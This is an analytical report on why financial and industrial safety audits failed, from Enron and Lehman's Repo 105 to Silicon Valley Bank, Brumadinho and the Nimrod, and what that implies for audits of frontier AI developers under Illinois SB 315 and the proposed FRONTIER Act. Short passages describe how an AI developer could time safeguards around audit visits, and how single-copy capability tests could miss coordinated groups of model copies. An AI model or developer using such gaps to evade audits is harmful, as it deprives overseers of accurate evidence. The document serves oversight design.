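The fourth column shows the lead time a warning in the last report would have given. At Silicon Valley Bank, it was probably too short to repair the bank, so a useful warning would have had to come before the annual report.

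### Precise rules that companies designed around

Enron, an American energy trader, kept much of its debt in separate companies called special-purpose entities. Under US accounting practice, Enron could leave an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an outside investor controlled the entity, supplied equity worth at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk.

In 1997, Enron's managers set up an entity named Chewco to buy a $383 million stake in one of Enron's partnerships. To keep Chewco off Enron's books, outside investors had to put at least 3% of its capital at risk, or about $11.5 million. Barclays lent Chewco's nominal outside investors almost exactly that amount, but it also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, so more than half of that money was never at risk. William Powers, who led an investigation for Enron's board, concluded in 2002 that Chewco had failed the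 3% test.

A shortfall of less than $7 million meant that hundreds of millions of dollars of debt should have appeared in Enron's own accounts. When Enron corrected those accounts for Chewco and the partnership in November 2001, it cut its profits over four years by about $400 million and added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

Arthur Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had hidden the cash security from its auditors. If so, Chewco was partly a case of concealment. But Andersen knew these structures well. According to Powers, it had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and on partnerships run by Enron's finance chief. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, and wrote in their notes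 that fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept the client, and Andersen's clean report that month gave investors no indication of the discussion.

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, used a different accounting rule to look less indebted at the end of each quarter. The bankruptcy court appointed Anton Valukas to investigate, and *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) describes how the method worked.

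Banks often raise cash for a few days by handing over securities and promising to buy them back, a deal known as a repo. A repo is effectively a loan, so the securities and the debt both stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman used a variant it called Repo 105, in which it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. It considered this larger cushion enough to record the deal as a sale under SFAS 140, the US accounting standard on transfers of financial assets. Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts before the quarter ended, then borrowed money a few days later to buy the securities back.

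Investors were watching Lehman's net leverage, the ratio of its net assets to its tangible equity. Repo 105 lowered that ratio by reducing the assets and leaving the equity unchanged.

| End of quarter | Repo 105 | Published net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

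Lehman's leverage did fall in spring 2008, so Repo 105 distorted the reported level of leverage more than its trend. But Valukas found no convincing business reason for the deals. They cost more than ordinary repos with the same securities, and Lehman did more of them just before each reporting date. In April 2008, the executive who soon became Lehman's president called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". No US law firm would give Lehman the legal opinion it needed, so it relied on an opinion under English law and sent American securities through its London subsidiary.

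In Valukas's view, Lehman's accounts could mislead investors even if every Repo 105 transaction complied with SFAS 140, because Lehman never disclosed the practice or its obligation to repay the cash. He did not decide whether the transactions complied.

Ernst & Young had known about Lehman's Repo 105 accounting policy for years. Its lead partner told Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, that the firm had reviewed the policy only in theory and that the audit did not require it to consider the volume or timing of the deals. The document Lehman supplied for the 2007 audit gave volumes only up to February of that year. Yet Repo 105 changed Lehman's net leverage by 1.7 to 1.9, and an Ernst & Young working paper recorded that Lehman considered an error large enough to reopen a closed balance sheet if it changed net leverage by 0.1.

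On 12 June 2008, Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division, also warned two of the auditors that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of May. Lehman filed for bankruptcy 95 days later. Valukas concluded there was a "colorable claim" of negligence against Ernst & Young, partly because it had not told the board's audit committee about Repo 105 or Lee's allegations. As The D&O Diary explains, the phrase means there is enough credible evidence to support a claim, so it is well short of a finding of guilt.

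Ernst & Young replied that Lehman's 2007 accounts were fairly presented under US accounting principles, according to Accountancy Age's *E&Y "negligent" in Lehman audits, report claims*. That reply didn't address what the firm learned from Lee in 2008. Henry Kaufman, a Lehman director, told Valukas that a change of about two points in net leverage was not significant, but regulators, rating agencies and other directors said they would have wanted to know.

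A safety audit that examines an AI developer only on fixed dates would be open to the same trick. The developer could restrict access to a dangerous internal model just before the auditor arrived and restore it afterwards. The auditor would need records from between visits to catch this.

### Estimates that the auditor accepted

Carillion, a British construction company, had contracts that lasted for years. Accounting rules let it record revenue as the work progressed, based on managers' estimates of each contract's final cost. It could also count money from disputed claims against customers if it thought the customers would probably pay. The rules set no numerical threshold for when an estimate was too optimistic.

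KPMG approved Carillion's 2016 accounts on 1 March 2017. In July, Carillion announced an £845 million writedown on its contracts, and it went into liquidation the following January. KPMG had audited the company for 19 years and earned £29 million in fees.

In 2023, the FRC fined KPMG £21 million after a discount for cooperation. It found that the auditors had failed to respond to signs that Carillion's core business was losing money and that short-term measures were propping up its cash flow. They had also accepted managers' estimates that looked unreasonable. Vague accounting rules didn't protect KPMG, but the penalty came more than five years after the collapse, and an auditor who expects to defend a judgment that far in the future has less reason to confront a client today.

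Clearer rules on disputed claims might have helped, since auditors in Nelson's survey data corrected more of their clients' stretched judgments under precise standards. Auditors can also test estimates without a precise rule, by comparing last year's estimates with what happened. If a company's contracts keep turning out worse than its managers predicted, the auditor has grounds to reject this year's figures. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly check the developer's past predictions about how well its safeguards would withstand attack.

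### A check that the auditor did not make

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in accounts that trustees managed for it in Asia. Auditors can check such a claim simply by writing to the bank themselves and having it reply to them directly. But according to the Financial Times, EY (formerly Ernst & Young) went at least three years without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, relying instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard.

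In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing Wirecard held money with them were false. EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and short sellers accused the company of wrongdoing in 2016. In early 2019, the newspaper reported allegations of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator, the authority best placed to act on these warnings, instead banned short selling of the shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. EY issued another clean audit report that April, years after the first public warnings.

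A former EY partner, Joe Howie, has since alleged in a lawsuit that a Wirecard executive offered an EY forensic specialist a bribe to stop investigating the company. Bloomberg Tax reported in November 2025 that EY had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Howie had no first-hand knowledge of fraud at any client. If the allegation is true, EY had an unusually strong reason to check the cash directly with the banks said to hold it.

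More precise accounting rules would not have helped, because everyone agreed on what it meant for the money to exist. A regulator might have caught the problem by repeating some of EY's checks, as the colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat. EY has changed how it confirms cash balances since the scandal. Confirming a balance directly with the bank can still fail if someone inside the bank is part of the fraud, but the fraudster then has to corrupt a second organisation.

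AI auditors face a similar choice when they check how a developer used an internal model. They can accept the developer's summary of the logs or get the records directly from the system or cloud provider that produced them. The summary is cheaper, but its value depends on the developer's honesty.

### A danger outside the audit's scope

Silicon Valley Bank took large deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank report bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. At the end of 2022, the bank reported such bonds at $91.3 billion, but their market value was $76.2 billion.

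The loss would disappear if the bank could wait. But 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

KPMG had issued its clean report 14 days earlier. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the audit in detail. KPMG charged $10.9 million for it, and more than 250 people spent over 40,000 hours on the work, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain what the auditors missed.

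The day before KPMG issued its report, it completed a checklist of 64 events or conditions that might threaten the bank's survival and answered "no" to all of them. The staff considered six of these answers wrong. The clearest example was KPMG's "no" on whether the share price had fallen by more than 20% in 12 months, when it had fallen by about 66% during 2022. KPMG's lead partner, Jack Pohlman, called this answer a "documentation error" but defended the other five.

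His defence is stronger for some answers than for others. One checklist item covered abrupt and unexplained changes in senior management, such as the chair, chief executive, finance chief or controller. The bank's chief risk officer had left, but Pohlman knew the reason and said she had stayed on as a consultant. An item about losing key managers without replacing them fits her departure better, since the post was vacant for about eight months. The "no" to a question about regulatory inquiries into the bank's operations is much harder to defend, because the Federal Reserve had examined the bank's governance and risk management and was preparing an enforcement action, and KPMG had seen its letters.

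A "yes" would have required the auditors to write down why the condition didn't threaten the bank, though it might not have led to a public warning. KPMG's team at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, wrote such an explanation for one personnel change and still gave a clean report. In another working paper on Silicon Valley Bank, KPMG discussed rising interest rates and the troubles of the bank's clients. It then cited the growth in total assets from $211.3 billion to $211.8 billion as a sign that there was no substantial doubt about the bank's ability to stay in business. Total assets were a poor measure of the danger from rising rates, because the bank could report most of its bonds at cost however far their market value fell.

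More broadly, KPMG replied that auditors check the accounts and do not judge a client's business strategy. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025) quotes others who largely agree. Dan Goelzer, a former member of the US audit regulator's board, said a clean opinion doesn't mean a company is stable. Kris Bennatti of the research company Hudson Labs said the Senate report misunderstood the purpose of audits, and pointed out that the bank had described its risks in its annual filing. The subcommittee's staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken any auditing standard.

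The reply is less convincing for the bonds than for the rest of the bank's strategy. The bank could report the bonds at cost only if it was able to hold them to maturity, which depended on its depositors staying. The danger to the business therefore also affected whether the bonds were reported correctly. The bank had also deleted from its annual filing an estimate of how higher interest rates would reduce its long-term value, after breaching its own limit on that measure for months. KPMG reviewed a draft that showed the deletion, and Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff found no sign that KPMG had asked why.

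KPMG also had a commercial reason to avoid a dispute. The bank's board was considering bids from other auditors, and KPMG's chief operating officer made a surprise visit to a closed board meeting to help keep the business. The firm was also reviewing a request from the bank's chief executive for a $3–4 million sponsorship. The Senate report contains no direct evidence that any of this affected the audit opinion.

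First Republic Bank failed on 1 May 2023. KPMG's staff had doubts about the assumptions behind the bank's assessment of whether it could survive, but did not mention them to its directors at a meeting ten days before the failure. Fear of starting a run could explain why a bank's auditor keeps such doubts from the public, but not why it keeps them from the directors.

A private warning to the Federal Reserve would have added less at Silicon Valley Bank, because the Fed already knew about the bank's weak risk management and was slow to act on it. An auditor with a wider scope would have found and reported the problem better, but that might not have made anyone respond sooner.

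### Which remedy fits which failure

More precise standards might have helped KPMG challenge Carillion, but they were irrelevant to the missing check at Wirecard. At Enron, changing the percentage would have given managers a new target. A longer checklist for Silicon Valley Bank would have had little effect unless the auditors had to report the answers to someone.

US accounting rule-makers changed their rules after both Enron and Lehman. In 2003, they largely replaced the 3% figure with a test of who bears most of an entity's losses or receives most of its gains. The new test was harder to plan around but required more judgment. In 2011, they removed the condition about collateral that had made Repo 105 possible, though companies could still find other gaps. Neither change would have been enough if auditors had continued to approve transactions one at a time. At Lehman, the auditor also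 needed a duty to consider the combined effect of the transactions on the accounts.

If a danger is outside an audit's scope, the standard can widen the scope or require the auditor to state clearly what it excluded. Jim Cox, a law professor at Duke University, suggested to Bloomberg Government that auditors list the reasons they think a company will survive, along with its vulnerabilities. Under this rule, KPMG might still have expected Silicon Valley Bank to survive, but it would have had to explain why it expected this despite the bank's uninsured deposits and falling bond prices.

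Making auditors more independent of their clients could have helped in several of these cases. But an independent auditor would still have needed to write to Wirecard's bank, and could still have treated Silicon Valley Bank's deposits as outside its job.

A single AI audit could fail in all these ways. The developer might time its safeguards to suit the audit, and the auditor might accept optimistic estimates, rely on the developer's copies of its logs, and ignore a danger that the safety framework doesn't mention. A law that made the framework more precise would address only some of these problems.

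### The limits of looking back at disasters

Investigators read these five companies' files because the companies failed, and the files of companies that survive rarely get the same scrutiny. Many healthy companies might have similar e-mails and careless checklists, so finding them at a failed company doesn't show how well they predict failure. The five cases also don't show how often an auditor's private objection prevented a collapse. Research on going-concern warnings counts false alarms as well as missed failures, so it is a better guide to how often auditors are wrong.

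The choice of cases makes the people who gave early warnings look more reliable, too. Short sellers were right about all five companies, but this list leaves out the healthy companies they attacked. They also profit when others believe them. Their record here is a reason for auditors to investigate their claims, but not to accept them.

Hindsight also makes some facts look more important than they seemed at the time. KPMG told the Senate investigators that stock analysts had expected Silicon Valley Bank's shares to match or beat the market, and it cited a Barclays note from 26 February 2023, less than two weeks before the collapse. But the day before Pohlman signed off the checklist, he had sent his colleagues a newspaper article about the bank's $15 billion of unrealised losses. The evidence that KPMG should have predicted the run is weak, but the evidence that it should have recorded known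 risks accurately is much stronger, because that judgment doesn't depend on what happened next.

The same test helps with the other cases. Before each company collapsed, an observer could have seen that EY had no reply from Wirecard's bank, and that Ernst & Young's review of Repo 105 did not consider how much Lehman was using it. At Carillion, knowing about the £845 million write-down that followed makes it harder to judge whether KPMG should have rejected a particular estimate.

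### What reform followed

Enron's collapse led to the largest change. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services auditors can sell to their clients and created the PCAOB, which some people now see as a model for overseeing AI auditors. The Act also required audits of large companies' internal controls over financial reporting. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion and reported that these controls were effective. That conclusion may have been correct, because the weaknesses the Federal Reserve criticised were mostly outside financial reporting.

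After Wirecard collapsed, Germany raised the limits on auditors' liability and required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. In 2023, the country's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years. The ban was probably the more serious penalty for a firm of EY's size.

The United States has done little so far in response to the bank failures. In September 2024, the PCAOB reported that some bank auditors had not reconsidered their risk assessments or going-concern judgments as market conditions changed. The Senate staff recommended stronger regulation of auditors, more competition for audit work and an office for whistleblowers. Bloomberg Tax said in November 2025 that such reforms were unlikely to progress in a Republican-controlled Congress.

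Carillion's collapse led the British government to promise a stronger audit regulator and wider reform. In January 2026, about eight years after the company went into liquidation, the government dropped the legislation because it would cost companies too much. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reports that leading shareholder and business groups wrote to the business secretary in protest, citing several later collapses that they linked to weak auditing and governance.

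According to Board Agenda, the government also believed that audit quality had improved since Carillion. The FRC's inspection results only weakly support that belief, since they don't show whether auditors warned of failures. In March 2026, the FRC announced that it would carry out fewer inspections and rely more on audit firms' own quality systems. This will save money but make it harder to tell whether the improvement has lasted.

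## Safety audits before industrial disasters

Safety auditors in mining, aviation and manufacturing examine how an organisation controls a danger, so their work is closer to an AI safety audit than financial auditing is. Some have failed in the same ways as the auditors of Wirecard and Silicon Valley Bank, by trusting the client's documents or leaving the main danger out of scope. But in the two disasters described below, the safety documents contained signs of danger months or years before anyone died.

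### What ordinary safety audits change

*Audit masquerade* (2024), by the safety researchers Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examined 327 corrective actions, the changes that companies are supposed to make after an audit. Its subtitle describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment" for serious safety problems. Hutchinson discussed the work on the podcast The Safety of Work, and the episode notes list a weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements.

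James Kell, a former construction executive, gives an example of this in his podcast episode *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*. Staff at one of his building sites proudly showed him their safety folders, which were all in order. He then looked outside and saw that the edge of a raised deck had no handrail.

A corrective action that changes only paperwork can still be useful, since a better inspection schedule can lead someone to find a cracked pipe. Because corrective actions are only indirectly linked to accidents, a count of them can't show how many injuries the audits prevented. It can show what the audits led companies to do, and it has an advantage over studies of disasters, which start from cases that ended badly.

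Generic criteria are one likely cause of the problem. Wassenaar (2024), citing Hutchinson and colleagues among others, writes in *Twice as likely to die* that criteria that don't match a company's own risks can produce corrective actions that miss the real issues. Another likely cause is where auditors look. Bjelle and Sydnes, in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, found that companies managed safety largely informally, through workers' experience. The auditors concentrated on formal documents and gathered their evidence at higher levels of the organisation.

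Companies also prepare for the visit, and Hutchinson told Kell that auditors in his research spoke at length about sites staging a kind of theatre for the day. An auditor may have to accept that a company technically meets the criteria while knowing that something isn't right. Precise criteria make it harder to object, because the auditor can't point to one that the company has failed.

Wassenaar's broader case against auditing is weaker. Between 2016 and 2022, New Zealand's rate of workplace deaths was about twice Australia's, even though a 2015 law requires company officers to verify that their organisation manages safety properly, which they often do by commissioning audits. But New Zealand modelled that law partly on Australia's, so the duty itself can't explain the gap. The two countries' different mix of industries might explain some of it.

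### Audits that fail silently

An audit that misses a hazard can produce the same clean report as an audit of a safe site. Hutchinson calls this failing silently. The company learns nothing from the failure until an accident, and its managers may worry less until then than they would have without an audit. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted.

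Hutchinson's example is the ventilation plan at Pike River, a New Zealand coal mine that exploded. The plan appeared to follow the best international standards and to contain sensible controls, but it could not work in practice. An auditor who compared the plan with a standard could have approved it. A frontier developer's safety framework could have the same defect if, for example, it committed the company to shutting down a dangerous model but the company had no working way to do so.

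A second paper by Hutchinson, *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analyses the counterfactual logic of investigators after a disaster, meaning their claims about what would have happened if the audit had been different. For example, the claim that a proper audit would have prevented an explosion is true only if every later step in the early-warning process would also have worked, down to a manager making the repair in time. Investigators have good evidence that the audit missed something, but usually much less evidence about those later steps.

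Researchers could test audits more directly by sending two teams to the same site and comparing their findings, as the Gujarat trial did with pollution readings. *Occupational health and safety management audit instruments*, a literature review that the Institute for Work & Health finished in 2005, found little published research on whether safety management audits were reliable or measured what they were supposed to.

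### A dam that an auditor declared stable

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. About 10 million cubic metres of sludge poured over the site and nearby settlements, killing at least 270 people. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable about four months earlier, in a review that the mine's owner, Vale, had commissioned.

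Engineers describe the stability of a dam with a factor of safety:

F = available strength ÷ strength needed to stay standing

The dam fails if F drops below 1. The most worrying scenario for a wet tailings dam (one that holds mining waste) is liquefaction, in which the waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers therefore also calculate F for "undrained" conditions, in which water can't escape quickly enough to relieve the pressure. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that TÜV SÜD's undrained analysis gave an F of 1.09, below the margin engineers normally expect.

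A margin of 9% is reassuring only if the measurements behind it are good. If the true strength was 10% lower than the auditors assumed, the factor of safety was 1.09 × 0.9, or about 0.98, and the dam should already have failed under those conditions. The calculation relied on unreliable water-pressure data, and none of the inclinometers, which detect movement inside the dam, had been installed correctly. The auditors knew that the whole dam would fail at once if it liquefied, but without an earthquake analysis or a study of the foundation, they had no information on what might trigger liquefaction.

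TÜV SÜD did report problems, including cracks in the drainage channels, and made 17 recommendations, according to Engineering News' *Audit of burst Brazil dam found issues with drainage, monitoring*. It also recommended a new system to detect tiny movements in the soil. But TÜV SÜD concluded in the same report that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2019). Vale said after the collapse that it had followed the recommendations. A reader who wanted to know whether the dam could stay as it was would have looked at the certificate, which indicated that it could.

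TÜV SÜD said in its defence that the declaration described the dam's condition when it was sent to Vale, which is reasonable if something changed afterwards. Brazil's federal police concluded in 2021 that exploratory drilling into the dam had triggered the liquefaction, while another investigation attributed it to slow movements that built up inside the dam. Even if the police are right, a dam that one drill hole could bring down already had very little safety margin, as TÜV SÜD's own calculation had shown.

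Better monitoring might not have given a warning either. Parts of the lower dam moved by 10 to 30 millimetres in the year before it collapsed, but this was consistent with ordinary long-term settlement and would not on its own have shown that the dam was going to fail. The low factor of safety was probably the best warning available, and it came early enough to move people out from below the dam.

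Vale commissioned the audit, so TÜV SÜD had the usual reason to avoid a verdict its client would dislike, though this doesn't prove that commercial pressure changed the verdict. *Vale's industrial disaster in Brumadinho* (Botelho, 2023), a University of São Paulo thesis, concludes that financial considerations prevailed over dam safety and that Vale set aside whatever it had learned from an earlier dam disaster in the same state, at Mariana.

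### An aircraft safety case with unresolved hazards

The British armed forces used a much looser criterion for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. From 2002, military equipment needed a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Safety cases are goal-based, meaning that the people who write them decide how to demonstrate safety and reviewers judge whether they succeed.

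The RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case in the preceding years, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

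In his report on the loss of the Nimrod aircraft XV230, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air ducts. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the work and that they could sign it off. The safety case was approved with these gaps about two years before the crash.

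In November 2004, one of those ducts ruptured on another Nimrod. The review treated this as a missed warning, because it was physical evidence of a hazard that nobody had properly assessed. A safety case should have given engineers a reason to re-examine the hazard. But if they believed the case was complete, they could more easily treat the rupture as an isolated fault to repair.

The reviewer failed partly because BAE Systems misled it, and financial auditors often cite similar concealment in their defence. But an independent adviser's job is to check what it is told in meetings. Checking the hazard list would have required much less engineering judgment than working out whether a fuel leak could reach a hot pipe. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *The Nimrod Review*.

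The government accepted 80 of the Haddon-Cave review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the Military Aviation Authority, a UK regulator set up in April 2010. One rejected proposal was to rename safety cases "risk cases", which might have discouraged writers from assuming that a system was safe. The review also called for safety cases to be succinct, accessible and easy to understand, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Shorter documents are easier to check, but they can still omit an important hazard.

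### Precise and loose criteria in the two disasters

The auditors at Brumadinho had a numerical measure of safety and the Nimrod's reviewers had a safety goal, but a bad finding did not automatically block approval in either case. TÜV SÜD could calculate a thin safety margin and still certify the dam, and the Nimrod's reviewers could accept a safety argument that left 40% of the hazards open.

A fixed minimum would have made the dam's certificate harder to justify, but it would also have given engineers a reason to adjust the inputs. If the rule had required a factor of safety of at least 1.3, an engineer could have reached it by assuming that the waste was 19% stronger. Tax preparers facing a numerical threshold did something similar in the experiment by Cuccia and colleagues. Brumadinho's data were so unreliable that it would have been difficult to prove the engineer wrong. A minimum would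 therefore also need a rule about data quality, such as refusing certification when the instruments don't work.

The Nimrod safety case could have benefited from a different kind of precise rule, a ban on approval while any catastrophic hazard remained open. Nobody would have had to predict anything about fuel leaks or ducts to write that rule, and engineers could still have decided how to assess each hazard. BAE Systems could have responded by closing hazards carelessly, and Haddon-Cave found many errors in the risk categories it did assign. But if the company had falsely recorded a hazard as closed, a later inspector would have had a specific claim to check.

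For frontier AI, this suggests that rules should specify precisely what must stop an approval but leave auditors more freedom in how they investigate. For example, an auditor might have to withhold a favourable conclusion if the developer had not finished a test for a catastrophic risk, or if the test's logs were missing. The auditor would still need to judge whether a completed test was any good. It is impossible to tell from two disasters how many safe projects such a rule would delay, and the delays could be considerable if developers left trivial items unfinished.

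### Evidence that outside checks improve safety

Any case against safety audits should account for the industries that credit outside checks with much of their progress. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, argues in *Culture follows structure* that aviation, nuclear power and rail achieved "transformative reductions in harm" by making safety management a legal requirement. One of the four parts of such a system is assurance, or checking honestly that the controls work. But these industries also had to set policy, name senior people as accountable, and identify hazards in advance, and their equipment improved too. Their record supports combining audits with other requirements, but it doesn't show how much the audits contributed.

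According to a research summary from Safe Work Australia, government inspections get managers' attention and encourage them to take preventive action. Prosecution also prompts companies to reconsider how they manage safety, but this effect is more likely in the companies prosecuted than in others. That is a problem in a field with few companies and rare disasters, where a developer may never see a close competitor punished. Regular inspections can take place before any disaster happens.

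Parker's *Final Progress Report* describes inspections of machine hazards at 221 small American metal-fabrication businesses. The inspections showed a need for improvement in many areas, including lockout/tagout, the practice of cutting off a machine's power and locking the switch before anyone repairs it. Safety consultants from insurance companies then proved effective at spreading a safety programme through committees of managers and employees, though this doesn't establish that injuries fell. Unlike many auditors, these consultants could look at the machines directly and worked for companies that stood to pay for accidents.

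The Gujarat trial provides the clearest measured gain from an audit reform in the evidence so far. More honest audits led the dirtiest plants to pollute less. The auditors took physical measurements, and the regulator used them. The evidence is much weaker for audits of documents whose results no regulator uses. An AI audit could be more like the Gujarat audits if auditors tried to break the developer's safeguards themselves and sent the results to someone with the power to delay a release.

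Parker also suggests that a reliable self-audit checklist could replace some visits by outside auditors and so reach many more businesses. This makes sense for thousands of small workshops, where inspecting each one is expensive and the owner gains little from a false answer about a missing machine guard. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the savings would be small, and a developer that wants to release a model before its rivals has much more reason to rate itself too favorably.

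## What laws, bills and pledges require of AI safety audits

No frontier developer in the United States yet has a legal duty to let an outside auditor examine its safety practices. Illinois will be the first state to impose one. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits it requires begin in January 2028. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

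The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need regular adequacy assessments from a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce.

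The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a pledge by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that it is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER adequacy assessment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
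| Status | Law | Bill | Bill | Voluntary pledge |
| Criteria | Section 10 of the Act, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Auditing standard | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" | Federal rules, and methods the government approves for each verifier | None |
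| Reporting threshold | Material deviations | Material deviations | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness, with urgent reports for imminent risks | None |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Company |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, and the report must describe any limits | Not specified |
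| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months | Not specified |
| Recipients | Developer first, then the state and public within 30 days, with redactions | Developer first, then the government and public within 30 days | Government and developer at the same time, then the public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalties for the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None |

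None of these texts requires auditors to be randomly assigned or paid from a central fund, as they were in the Gujarat trial. The rules for the Illinois audit and the federal compliance audit forbid payments that depend on the result, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. A developer therefore can't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year.

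Illinois auditors also have weaker rights of access than federal auditors would. The state law grants them access to "materials" but doesn't mention staff or computer systems. A developer could argue that it must hand over a test report but need not let the auditor question the engineers or rerun the test. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or keep copies, which would make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

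### What the Illinois audit covers

Law firms disagree about the scope of the Illinois audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act in general. FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, written before the bill became law, describes it as a check on whether the developer follows its own safety framework.

The clause that creates the audit refers to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, so neither description is quite right. Under that section, a developer must write, publish and follow a framework, review it every year, and justify any major change. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

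The duty to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15, not Section 10, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported an incident. The auditor can check whether staff followed the developer's procedure for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework has to describe it. Leaving out the reporting duty is a serious omission for early warning, because an unreported incident may be the clearest sign of a larger problem. The audit also doesn't cover the protections for whistleblowers.

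Another clause in the Act gives Skadden's reading some support. It lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law requires audits of incident reporting that are at least as strict as those in the Illinois Act. The Illinois General Assembly may therefore have assumed that its own audit covered incident reporting. However, this clause only sets conditions for accepting a federal law, and the clause that creates the Illinois audit explicitly gives it a narrower scope.

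The audit is still broader than FMG Law suggests. Section 10 lists ten topics that every framework must address, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. If a framework left out internal use, an auditor applying Section 10 would have to report the omission, which an auditor who compared the company only with its framework would miss.

How the auditor should work is much less clear. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the standards for auditing financial accounts, which don't cover testing a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Another standard, ISAE 3000, does cover audits of matters other than financial accounts. The technology trade group NetChoice therefore went too far when, according to the blog AnIntent, it told lawmakers that the bill created an impossible burden because there were no recognised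 standards, certified auditors or established methods for these audits. But NetChoice has a point about methods, and the Act doesn't assign any agency to develop them.

The Act also does not define "substantially complied", "material deviations" or "financial interest". It is unclear, for example, whether a consulting firm that earns millions of dollars from a developer for other work has a financial interest in that developer.

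### When a developer follows a framework that misses a serious risk

Suppose a developer's framework requires testing whether each new model can break into computer networks. In February 2028, an auditor confirms that staff ran every test on time and that no model exceeded the danger threshold. But the framework doesn't address groups of copies working together, and each test used only one copy of a model. The company's engineers run hundreds of copies together, and the auditor believes such a group could carry out a major cyberattack.

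The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 and describe any material deviations. The developer here has probably complied, because Section 10 requires a framework that describes how the developer approaches thresholds, safeguards and internal use, and this framework does that. The auditor could argue that a description that ignores groups of models is incomplete. The developer could reply that the law requires it to describe its approach but sets no minimum quality for that approach. Experiments on financial auditors suggest that the developer would often win this argument, because auditors find it hard to object without a clear rule.

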